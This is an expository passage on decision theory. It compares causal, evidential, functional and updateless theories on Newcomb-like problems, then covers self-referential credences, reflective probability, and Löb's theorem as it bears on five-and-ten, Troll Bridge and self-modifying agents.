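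The seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance, which weakens a causal theorist's possible reply that a sensible buyer would be unpredictable. Suppose she is right 55% of the time and puts in $2.10 instead of $3. The buyer thinks at least one box is worth $1.05 or more, but the box he buys is worth only 0.45 × $2.10 on average, or about 95 cents. Most people are at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, out of about 2.2 million. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller knows its code, she can predict its choice perfectly.

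The buyer could toss a coin to choose between the boxes, but causal decision theory never gives him a reason to prefer this to picking the box that seems better. The seller could also watch for coin tosses and empty both boxes if she sees one.

The buyer could also use a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, instead of a single distribution. Suppose the set includes one distribution on which the first box is probably empty and another on which the second box is probably empty. If he judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it, he buys nothing. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is better by $1,000 on every distribution. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest this repair, although they call their example "devastating" for orthodox causal decision theory. The example is therefore a strong argument against using causal decision theory with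 precise credences, but a weaker one against taking both boxes.

### Smoking, cancer and termites

The standard objection to evidential decision theory is set in a world where an arterial lesion makes the people who have it love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Smoking itself does not cause cancer, and only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, the numbers are the same as in Newcomb's problem. An evidential reasoner compares expected values of $990,000 for not smoking and $11,000 for smoking, and doesn't smoke, while a causal reasoner smokes. The evidential reasoner's choice seems silly, because giving up cigarettes does not remove the lesion.

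The philosopher Ellery Eells developed the "tickle" defence, which starts from the fact that the lesion has to influence the choice somehow, presumably by causing a craving. Suppose an agent notices the craving and raises its credence that it has the lesion to 0.9. If the lesion affects the choice only through the craving, this credence will stay at 0.9 whether or not the agent smokes. Smoking is then worth $1,000 more than abstaining, so an evidential reasoner smokes after all.

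The defence requires the agent to know its own desires. It can also prove too much. If the agent can observe in itself whatever the predictor relied on, the same argument leads it to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares think philosophers should abandon the smoking example. If the population consists of evidential reasoners, none of them smoke, so smoking is not correlated with the lesion. If its members decide in some other way, it is not clear that the statistics apply to the agent.

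They prefer an example that the tickle defence does not cover. An agent hears a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. A reliable and honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, then decides whether to send the agent a letter demanding $1,000. She sends it only if there are no termites and she predicts that the agent will pay, or if there are termites and she predicts that it will refuse. She explains this rule in the letter. An evidential reasoner who receives the letter concludes that its house has no termites if it pays and has them if it refuses. It prefers losing $1,000 to losing $1,000,000, so it pays, however well it knows its own beliefs and desires.

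Paying does not affect whether a house has termites. Suppose 1% of such rumours are true. People who would refuse lose an average of $10,000 to termites. People who would pay lose the same $10,000, and also pay the predictor whenever their houses are sound, which costs them another $990 on average. An evidential theorist can reply that among people who receive the letter, those who pay are much better off than those who refuse. Both comparisons are correct, so the dispute is about which group the agent should compare itself with.

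### Choosing the output of a procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory on which the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem but smokes in the smoking lesion problem. They imagine two calculators on opposite sides of the world working out 6,288 + 1,048. Neither affects the other, but both show 7,336 because they compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the results "subjunctively depend" on that function. Someone who predicts an agent by modelling its reasoning is like a second calculator, but a lesion isn't, because it does no reasoning about what the agent will do.

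In functional decision theory, the agent chooses the output of its own decision procedure, as follows:

1. It includes in its model of the world a variable for the output of its decision procedure, given its current beliefs and observations.
2. For each possible output, it sets the variable to that value and works out what else would change. This includes its own act, and also a copy's act or a competent prediction. Everything that does not depend on the output stays as it was.
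3. It calculates the expected utility in each case and produces the best output.

The formula resembles the causal one:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(FDT(x) = a)) × U(o),

where FDT(x) is the output of the procedure given the agent's beliefs and observations x. In Newcomb's problem, setting the output to "take only box B" gives the box a 99% chance of being full, so the agent compares $990,000 with $11,000. In the smoking problem, changing the output does not change the probability of cancer, so the agent smokes. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, later presented the theory in a philosophy journal.

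| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take only box B | Take only box B |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Boxes at $1 each | Buy one | Buy neither | Buy neither |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Don't smoke (without the tickle defence) | Smoke |
| Termite letter | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay |

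In the last of these problems, due to the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds someone dying in the desert. She offers a lift to town in return for $1,000 on arrival, and can tell with 99% accuracy whether the promise to pay is sincere. Paying brings no further benefit once the traveler is in town, so causal and evidential reasoners would both keep the money, and the driver will probably leave them behind. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, these reasoners lose an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Someone who would really pay loses an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.

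Updateless decision theory is an earlier proposal with similar recommendations. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, imagines an agent that is a program and knows its own code. The agent starts with a list of other programs that might describe the universe, a probability for each, and a utility for each way they might run. When it receives an input, it finds every place where one of these programs runs the agent's code, or anything logically equivalent, on that input. For each possible output, it estimates how all the programs would run if it gave that output. It picks the output with the highest expected utility according to the original probabilities, without using Bayes' rule to remove universes that its observations have ruled out.

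One of Dai's examples replaces the digit of pi in the earlier bet with a fair coin toss. The predictor asks for $100 after heads, and after tails she pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid the $100 after heads. Planning to pay is again worth $4,950 on average, so Dai's agent pays, even when it knows the coin landed heads. Causal and evidential reasoners would agree to this plan before the toss but refuse to pay after heads, according to *Updateless Decision Theory*.

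This is close to Savage's principle of looking before leaping. In the traffic report example, choosing the best plan before the broadcast gives the same result as updating on the report and then acting, because the payoff after a warning does not depend on what the agent would have done without one. The two methods can give different results in the coin problem, because the payoff after tails depends on what the agent would do after heads. Dai's agent still behaves like a Bayesian when nobody is predicting it. For example, when it guesses the colours of balls drawn from an urn, its best outputs are the probabilities Bayes' rule would give.

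### Recommendations that look absurd

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes. The left box is free to take but contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor who is wrong once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right box. Functional decision theory tells the agent to take the left box, because if the agent's decision procedure had that output, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not placed the bomb. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory should tell an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring to choose the best one.

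Before the prediction, taking the left box is an excellent policy because it saves $100 at negligible risk. But an agent who sees the bomb is in the one case where the policy fails. *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) similarly argues that a blackmail victim who can avoid ruin by paying $1 should pay, even though people known to refuse receive fewer threats. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over their lives with functional decision theory, but he thinks the right test is which act is best in the agent's actual situation.

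An engineer who wants to build a successful agent may well care more about how it does over its whole life than in any single situation. Schwarz recommends building a causal reasoner that cares about others. If each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma values the other's payoff as much as its own, cooperating adds 1 to their combined payoff whatever the other does, so a causal reasoner cooperates. This agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that such situations almost never arise.

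Functional decision theory can also make life worse for the people who follow it. Schwarz imagines someone for whom having children would mean a miserable life, and whose father probably faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If following the theory meant having no children, this person would probably never have been born. A follower who prefers a miserable life to none must therefore have children, while someone with the same father who follows causal decision theory could stay childless and happy.

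### Two missing definitions

A more basic objection is that the theory is incomplete. To carry out the second step of the procedure, an agent must know which things in the world depend on its output, and MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about this. A foreign calculator might show "−7,336" where ours shows "7,336". The two machines compute the same function if people there write positive numbers with a minus sign, but different functions if the sign means what it does here. Whether a predictor is running the agent's decision procedure depends on how we interpret symbols in the same way.

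Many predictors don't model the agent's reasoning. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and the predictor bases its prediction on nationality. On the most natural reading, this is a mere correlation under functional decision theory, like the lesion, so the agent should take both boxes. Yet people who take one box still tend to get rich. We can also imagine a series of cases in which a simple physical process gradually becomes a sophisticated predictor. At some point in the series, a tiny change would reverse the theory's recommendation, which MacAskill finds implausible.

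The agent must also know what would follow if its procedure gave an output other than the one it gives. An agent that uses a logical inductor has the same difficulty with actions it will not take, because the supposition that it takes one is mathematically false and therefore implies everything. Schwarz points out that the agent could then conclude both that box B would be full and that it would be empty.

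Yudkowsky and Soares admit that working out these dependencies is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They regard it as a technical difficulty, because people manage to think about what follows from conjectures that may be false, and about how others will predict them. People do manage this, but their intuitions conflict in the disputed cases that the theory was meant to settle. MacAskill therefore calls the theory a "promissory note". Dai's theory has the same gap. He assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to estimate the consequences of each output, but left open how it would work.

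Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a given option, which is an ordinary claim that might have been true. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) extends Pearl's diagrams with variables for the mechanisms behind the choices and events. The extended diagrams can express all three theories in the same notation, but somebody still has to decide which mechanisms the agent and the predictor share. This may be easier for programs that can read each other's code.

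Another option is to measure similarity by degrees. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that predict their own actions along with everything else. It treats two agents as similar to the extent that their rules for acting share information, for instance if a single short program can describe both. The functions they compute need not match exactly. The learner also never has to suppose a mathematical falsehood, because it is uncertain about its own actions and can treat them as evidence. But because it reasons evidentially, it would presumably still pay if it received the termite letter.

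## Beliefs and choices that undermine themselves

The causal reasoner who pays $1 for a box thinks, as soon as he has paid, that the box is probably empty. Oesterheld and colleagues reduced this situation to a simpler problem, the Simplified Adversarial Offer, in which a computer program chooses between two options. The safe option pays 1/2. The risky option pays 1 if the program chooses the safe option when run on this same problem, and 0 otherwise.

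Suppose the agent is a deterministic program that knows every logical fact and always picks the option worth more. The output of a deterministic program is a logical fact, so the agent knows what it will choose and what each option is worth. If it will choose the safe option, the risky one is worth 1, which is more than the safe one. If it will choose the risky option, that option is worth 0, which is less than the safe one. Either way it chooses an option it knows is worse, which contradicts the assumption that it always picks the better one, so no such agent can exist. Turing's program that predicts its own run and then does the opposite leads to a contradiction in the same way.

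An evidential reasoner would expect 1/2 on learning that it chose the safe option and 0 on learning that it chose the risky one, which seems to avoid the problem. But once it is certain that it will choose the safe option, it gives choosing the risky one a probability of 0, and calculating what to expect from the risky option means dividing by 0. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, points out that a little uncertainty often doesn't help. In its example, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent expects going right to turn out badly because a damaged agent would do other foolish things too, and if that is its only reason for going left, its reasoning is flawed.

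### What randomising changes

Now suppose the agent can randomise, and the prediction is a separate run of the same program with its own random numbers. If the program chooses the safe option with probability q, the risky option pays 1 with probability q. The agent's expected payoff is

q × 1/2 + (1 − q) × q = 1.5q − q².

| Probability of choosing the safe option | Value of the safe option | Value of the risky option | Agent's expected payoff |
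|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5625 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The payoff is highest, at 0.5625, when q is 0.75. But an agent that knows its q is 0.75 values the risky option at 0.75 and the safe one at 0.5, so it would rather take the risky option every time, and a program that does that earns nothing. The options are equally good only when q is 0.5. The agent then has no reason to change, but it earns no more than a program that always plays safe. To earn 0.5625, it has to treat q as a policy and take the safe option whenever the random draw selects it, even though it values the risky option 50% more.

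It is not obvious that rationality can require an agent to randomise. With the agent's credences held fixed, the value of a random mixture is an average of the values of the options in it, so it never exceeds the value of the best option. Randomising helps here only because the other run of the program also randomises, using different random numbers. If the predictor could copy the agent's random numbers, the risky option would yield 0 whenever the agent chose it, and the agent would get q/2.

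Oesterheld and colleagues concede that copying the numbers would usually be very hard, because a predictor would need the exact state of the machine and of any video stream or hardware device that feeds it. But they don't want a theory of rational choice to depend on such predictors being rare. The learning agent they propose comes to choose the safe option almost every time.

They also object to a common formal argument for randomising, that it lets a learner keep its regret low. Regret here is how much more the agent would have earned by always taking the better option, with the payoffs it actually faced held fixed. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent chooses the first of two options with probability p. The first option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second always pays p/4 more than the first. An agent that always chooses the first earns 3/4, and one that always chooses the second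 earns 1/4. The regret is p²/4, which is lowest when p is 0, so an agent that minimises its regret always chooses the second option and earns a third of what it could have.

### An appointment with Death

The best-known problem of this kind comes from a 1978 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, which Armendt (2019) quotes at length in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him to expect a visit the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him. Death works from an appointment book, written weeks earlier, that predicts where each person will be. The man dies if the book names the city he is in, and otherwise lives.

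Suppose the book is right 90% of the time, living is worth 1 and dying 0. If the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo is a, his credence that the book says Aleppo is 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a. Under causal decision theory, going to Aleppo is therefore worth 0.9 − 0.8a and staying in Damascus is worth 0.1 + 0.8a. The more he expects to be in one city, the better the other looks.

An evidential reasoner expects a 10% chance of survival in either city, so he stays if the camel costs anything. An agent following functional decision theory, which Levinstein and Soares offer as a solution, also stays. Death has probably predicted whichever city the man's decision procedure picks, so if he fled he would pay for a camel without improving his chance of survival.

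Richard Jeffrey proposed that a rational choice should be ratifiable. Roughly, an option is ratifiable if causal decision theory still rates it best once the agent is certain of choosing it. According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, this proposal brought an equilibrium concept into the theory of individual decisions. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable. In the Death in Damascus problem, neither city is ratifiable, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them is if Death cannot predict the coin.

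Sometimes no option still looks best once the agent knows he will choose it. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that the seller of the $1 boxes leaves both empty if she predicts that the buyer will choose at random. If he knows he will buy one box, the other looks better. If he knows he will buy neither, both probably contain $3, so buying one looks better. If he knows he will randomise, both are probably empty and he should keep his money.

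### Deliberating towards a tie

Brian Skyrms treated deliberation as a process that takes time. How the agent rates its options changes its credences about what it will do, and those credences change how it rates the options. He studied rules that "seek the good", under which the agent raises its credence in an act only when the act looks better than what it currently expects to get.

For example, suppose the man starts with a credence of 0.2 that he will go to Aleppo. Aleppo is then worth 0.74 and Damascus 0.26. If he repeatedly shifts his credence toward the better-looking city by half the difference between the two values, it goes from 0.2 to 0.44, 0.488 and 0.4976, and approaches 0.5. At 0.5 the cities look equally good and he has no reason to shift further. If he overreacts and shifts it by 1.25 times the difference, it alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. Armendt notes that he will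 still reach equilibrium if his reactions weaken over time.

James Joyce argues that an agent must use all the free information available before it acts. Its own changing inclinations are free information, so only its valuation at equilibrium should guide its choice. The options are tied at equilibrium, so the agent may pick either. Frank Arntzenius goes further and requires a rational agent to be at equilibrium all along. Armendt thinks neither requirement is needed. On his view, causal decision theory's recommendations are correct at each moment for the credences the agent then has, and someone short of time may act before reaching equilibrium. Finding the equilibrium can also be hard, and Armendt's practical advice is to just pick an option. If the camel costs the man 0.1, for example, the tie moves to a credence of 0.4375, which few people would work out in the time available.

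Armendt uses this view to answer Andy Egan, who offered a similar problem in 2007 as a counterexample to causal decision theory. Mary is deciding whether to shoot a rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10 and not shooting 0. She is a good shot, but most people who attempt murder have a brain lesion that also ruins their aim. While she thinks she is unlikely to shoot, she expects that she would hit, so causal decision theory favours shooting. Egan considers shooting plainly irrational, because if she shoots she will probably miss. Armendt replies that once Mary expects to shoot, the theory recommends against it, and that Egan has stopped the deliberation after one arbitrary step. When she expects not to shoot, she has reason to think she lacks the lesion, and shooting looks good again. This is a fair reply to the charge that the theory recommends shooting, but the theory still permits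 shooting at equilibrium, which Egan would presumably also reject.

Equilibrium also helps the man in Damascus less than it seems to. He values each city at 0.5 while undecided, but once he sets off, he should expect to die with probability 0.9. Arif Ahmed exploited this in 2014 by adding a merchant who, for a small fee, will toss a coin to decide the city. Death cannot predict the coin, so a man who uses it has an even chance of living. The causal reasoner won't pay, since he already values each city at 0.5.

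*Dicing with death*, a blog post about Ahmed's example, points out that the man cannot settle on either city, and that in the only equilibrium he seems to be exactly undecided and certain not to toss the coin. This defence is convincing if Death cannot foresee how an undecided man breaks a tie. If Death can, the coin raises the chance of survival from 10% to 50%, and refusing it seems a serious mistake. Theorists also disagree about whether ending in indecision counts as a "mixed" decision. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many cases this idea depends on calculating expected utility wrongly, and tentatively prefers Joyce's account.

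Schwarz describes a case in which deliberating to equilibrium is dangerous. Death's predictions are only 60% accurate, but Death's sister kills anyone who ends up unsure what to do. The man should apparently just pick one of the cities, yet neither choice is ratifiable. Schwarz wants decision theory to serve as instructions for building an ideal agent, and those instructions should also cover cases with no equilibrium.

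### Whether a deliberating agent can predict itself

This deliberation assumes that the man has a credence about where he will go. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny that he should have one while he is deciding. Levi argues from betting in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). Suppose a diner prefers red wine to white and can buy a ticket that pays $1 if she orders red. She should be willing to pay any price up to a dollar, because she can buy the ticket and then order red. If the price she would pay measures her credence, she is certain to order red. Ordering white is then not a real possibility for her, so she has nothing to decide. Levi concludes that agents should not have credences about their own options if those credences are supposed to guide bets, and that credences that don't guide bets are useless in deliberation.

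Wlodek Rabinowicz objected that her willingness to buy the ticket and order red together doesn't show what she would pay for the ticket by itself. Levi replied that as long as she controls what she orders, she never faces a choice about the ticket by itself. This seems right, but it suggests that her bets are a poor measure of her credence, not that she lacks one.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek disagrees with Spohn's remark that probably anyone would find it absurd to have credences about one's own options while deliberating. A diner who is still deciding can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and that either is more likely than a shot of petrol. On the Levi–Spohn view, her credences about what she will choose would also have to vanish when she starts deliberating and reappear when she stops, but Bayes' rule allows neither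 change.

Hájek's most damaging point is that gaps in an agent's credences about his own choices spread to other propositions. If he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he chooses Iraq, he can't have a credence about whether she will worry. Likewise, if the man in the Damascus case is sure that the book names whichever city he will choose, he can't have a credence about which city it names. That stops the oscillation, but causal decision theory needs that credence to value either city.

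An agent's view of its own choice does seem to be special. In an example from *Prediction and Decision* (2026), neuroscientists put a chip in your brain and tell you they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You predict that you will walk, but you haven't decided to. A decision also gives you a view of your future, but one based on your reasons for acting rather than on evidence about what is likely. The philosophers Liu and Price connect the Levi–Spohn view to this difference and argue that Joyce, who rejects the view, is committed to something close to it.

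*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the more modest claim that nobody can always predict a free agent, even if the agent never randomises and the predictor has full information about it. One example is an agent that hears each prediction and does the opposite. Even if this claim is true, a person could still predict most of her own choices correctly.

### A sentence about one's own credence

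The same trouble can arise when the agent has nothing to choose. In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), the philosopher Michael Caie studied sentences like S: "the agent's credence in S is below one half". An agent that is coherent, understands S and knows its own credences exactly has no stable credence in S. If its credence is below one half, it knows that S is true, so its credence should be 1. If its credence is one half or more, it knows that S is false, so its credence should be 0.

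Caie concluded that it can be rational to be incoherent. Suppose S is true exactly when the agent's credence in S is below one half. Let x be that credence and y the agent's credence in "not S", and measure inaccuracy by adding up their squared errors. If x is below one half, S is true and the squared error in x is more than 0.25. Otherwise S is false and the squared error in x is at least 0.25. The lowest possible total is therefore 0.25, reached when x = 0.5 and y = 1. These credences are incoherent because they add up to 1.5 instead of 1. The lowest total a coherent agent can reach is 0.5, with a credence of 0.5 in each.

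Catrin Campbell-Moore replied in 2015 that this standard has other consequences that are hard to accept. For example, suppose a separate, ordinary sentence R states that the agent's credence in S is below one half. When that credence is one half, R is false, so the most accurate credence in R is 0. The standard therefore requires the agent to have a credence of 0.5 in S and 0 in R, even though the agent knows that S and R are equivalent.

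Another reply is that Caie's calculation treats a credence as an act that changes the facts, whereas a credence should fit the facts as they are. Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein (2019) defend this general view of accuracy in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*. This reply blocks the argument for incoherence but leaves the agent in the position of the man in Damascus, because any credence it adopts gives it a reason to adopt a different one.

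The agent could refuse to have any credence in S. Hájek discusses such "blindspots" in general and points out a problem with them. If an agent has no credence in a statement, it can't calculate the expected utility of a free ticket that pays $1,000,000 if the statement is true, though it should obviously take the ticket. Refusing also doesn't work well for S in particular, because an agent with no credence in S doesn't have a credence below one half in it, so S is false, and the agent can work that out.

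The remaining assumption is that the agent knows its own credences exactly. This seems the best assumption to give up, because the argument depends on the agent distinguishing a credence of exactly one half from one slightly lower.

### A probability that describes itself

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) how much self-knowledge a coherent agent can keep. They took a language that includes arithmetic and added a symbol P for the agent's own credences, so that sentences can describe the credence in any sentence, including themselves. Tarski's theorem rules out a formula that picks out exactly the true sentences of such a language. Christiano and his co-authors asked instead for credences that obey a reflection principle. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

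if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

For example, an agent whose credence in φ is 0.7 is certain that this credence lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001. The principle does not require the agent to be certain that the credence is exactly 0.7.

They proved that, for any consistent set of axioms in the original language, some coherent credences give the axioms probability 1 and obey this principle. The proof takes any coherent credences P as a candidate, and looks for coherent credences Q that describe P correctly. This means that Q gives probability 1 to every true statement of the form "P(φ) is strictly between a and b". The argument then needs three facts:

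- Every candidate has at least one correct description. We can let the symbol in the language stand for P, and give probability 1 to whatever is then true.
- An average of two correct descriptions of P is also a correct description of P.
- If a series of candidates approaches P, and their descriptions approach Q, then Q describes P correctly. If P(φ) is strictly between a and b, the same is true of all the candidates late enough in the series, so their descriptions are certain of it, and therefore so is Q.

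A generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Nash used to prove that games have equilibria, then guarantees that some P is among its own correct descriptions. The third fact would fail if descriptions had to be exact. Suppose a sequence of candidates has credences of 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on in φ, approaching a candidate whose credence is 0.5. An exact description of each candidate in the sequence would assign probability 1 to the claim that the credence is not 0.5. The limit of these descriptions would do the same, so it would be wrong about the candidate whose credence is 0.5.

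The principle gives S a credence of exactly one half. If the credence were lower, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain of S. If it were higher, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain that S is false. The agent is therefore sure that its credence in S is within any given margin of one half, but gives even odds on whether it is below one half. These credences are coherent, and close to the prices a logical inductor gives such sentences. A logical inductor can be computed, but these credences cannot, because no program can have coherent credences in all the statements of arithmetic.

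The agent also can't be certain that it is coherent and obeys the reflection principle. Consider the sentence T, "the agent's credence in T is below 1". If that credence were below 1, the principle would make the agent certain that it was, and so certain of T. Its credence in T must therefore be 1. The agent is then certain that this credence is below 1, which is false, although the error is smaller than any positive fraction it could name. If it were also certain that it was coherent and obeyed the principle, it could follow this argument and conclude that its credence in T is 1, contradicting its certainty that the credence is below 1.

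## Agents that reason by proof about themselves

An agent with the credences that Christiano and his co-authors constructed cannot be certain that it is coherent. Similarly, an agent that relies on proofs cannot prove that everything it proves is true. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem causes problems for agents that work out the results of their own actions and for agents that must decide whether to trust a later version of themselves.

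### Löb's theorem

Logicians write □φ for the statement of arithmetic that φ has a proof. Other proofs can use □φ as a premise. PA ⊢ φ means that a proof of φ in Peano arithmetic really exists. Löb's theorem is

if PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

In words, if Peano arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it also proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove the statement "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ itself. Most mathematicians nevertheless accept the statement for every φ, because they think the axioms are true and the rules of proof preserve truth. If φ is "0 = 1", the statement amounts to "0 = 1 is not provable", which means that the axioms are consistent. So Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it also proves that 0 = 1. As Levine notes, this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

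The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent, in Peano arithmetic, to "if L is provable, then φ". If Peano arithmetic proved L, it would also prove "L is provable", and the two together imply φ. This argument can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves "if L is provable, then φ is provable". Now suppose Peano arithmetic also proves "if φ is provable, then φ". Then it proves "if L is provable, then φ", which is equivalent to L. So L is provable, and therefore φ is too.

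If the principle "whatever I can prove is true" is added as a new axiom, the enlarged system proves every statement, including false ones, because Löb's theorem applies to it as well. An axiom that whatever the old axioms prove is true can be added safely, but the new system still can't prove that everything it proves itself is true. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that a system's proof of its own consistency would be no reason to trust it, since an inconsistent system can prove anything.

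### Taking $5 instead of $10

Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. The agent is a program, the situation is another program that pays out whatever the agent takes, and the agent knows the code of both. It looks for a proof that taking the $5 would give it more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. *Embedded Agency* explains why this agent takes the $5 if it searches for long enough.

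Let φ be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing".

1. Suppose φ is provable.
2. The agent then finds a proof that the $5 is the better choice, and takes it.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of φ is true.
4. It does not take the $10. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever the "if" part is false, so the second half of φ is true too.
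5. So if φ is provable, φ is true. This follows from the code of the two programs, so Peano arithmetic can prove it.
6. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves φ.
7. The agent therefore finds a proof that the $5 is better, and takes the $5.

Every step of the proof is valid, and φ is true. The agent's mistake is to treat φ as a prediction of what would happen if it took the $10, but the second half of φ is true only because the agent doesn't take it. Thinking for longer won't correct this, because the proof contains no error to find.

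### Repairs and their costs

The agent could try short proofs first. It would then find the very short proof that taking the $10 yields $10 before it found the misleading one. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (UDT is updateless decision theory) shows that this works only if the payoff is easy to calculate. If the situation program does a long calculation before it pays out the $10, a correct proof of the payoff has to cover the whole calculation. The misleading proof stays short because it doesn't depend on what happens after the agent takes the $10, so the agent finds it first.

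The same post describes an agent that receives proofs from a separate program and checks them before acting. A badly designed or malicious program can still lead the agent to take the $5 by giving it only valid proofs.

In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) worked out exactly which search orders cause the mistake. The agent can ask an oracle whether any given statement is provable, which no real program could do. For each action, it goes through a list of possible payoffs and records the first one it can prove the action would yield. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. Ties aside, it takes the $5 if the first payoff it checks for the $10 is lower than both $5 and the first payoff it checks for the $5. For example, it makes the mistake if it first checks $0 for the $10 and $5 for the $5.

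Starting with the highest possible payoff for each action is the only order that guarantees the best result in every situation. If the agent could prove that it would not take an action, it could also "prove" that the action would yield the highest possible payoff, which would give it a reason to take that action.

Vladimir Nesov had proposed a rule that works in much the same way. Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action immediately. In the five-and-ten problem, the situation program guarantees that taking the $10 yields $10, so if φ is provable, it is also provable that the agent will not take the $10. Nesov's rule would then make the agent take the $10 instead of the $5, so the argument fails at the second step. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, the agent never finds a proof that triggers the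 rule, because taking the action would make the proved statement false.

This rule is known as playing chicken with the universe. Its drawback is that the agent deliberately keeps itself from knowing what it will do. Benson-Tilsen considers this unsatisfactory and adds that an agent able to edit its own code might delete the rule.

The agent could also choose at random occasionally, as long as it can't predict when. If it faces similar choices often enough, it will learn what each action yields. But what it learns from random choices can mislead it about deliberate ones. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent that occasionally acts at random applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. Stealing may benefit the agent as a rare random act, because the interviewer can't foresee it or doesn't think one theft is worth punishing. If the agent learned from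 this to steal deliberately, the interviewer would see that in its code and not hire it.

### A safe bridge that looks dangerous

In a related problem, an agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely, 0 for staying put, and −10 if the bridge blows up while it crosses. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Almost everyone believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the agent should cross. *Troll Bridge* shows why an agent that relies on proofs won't.

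Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, but crosses anyway. Its code lets it cross only if it has also proved that crossing yields 10 or 0. Both conclusions can be true only if the agent doesn't cross, yet Peano arithmetic can prove that it does by tracing its computation. Peano arithmetic is therefore inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and crossing yields −10. This shows that if it is provable that crossing yields −10, then crossing yields −10. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that crossing yields −10, and the agent doesn't cross.

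*A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* uses a similar set-up to argue that short proofs don't reliably show what an action would lead to. An action pays $10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and nothing otherwise, and the agent takes the action only if it can prove that the action pays $10. If the agent did take the action, Peano arithmetic could prove its own consistency, and so would be inconsistent. This is a short proof that the action pays nothing, although intuitively it would pay $10.

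*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* suggests that what an agent expects from an action need not match what it can prove about it. An agent could then prove that crossing the bridge yields −10 and still expect crossing to go well. The proof would not guarantee that the agent stays away, so the troll argument would fail. This seems reasonable for the bridge, but it leaves the agent's expectations about actions it won't take largely subjective, subject to a few coherence conditions that nobody has found yet.

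### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem also creates a problem for an agent that considers rewriting its own program. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that approve successors very similar to themselves, which then approve similar successors of their own, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple agent of this kind. It has a default action, such as doing nothing. An untrusted part of its program suggests other actions, and the agent takes one only if it comes with a valid proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. Anyone who trusts the axioms can see that the agent will do at least as well, in expectation, as its default.

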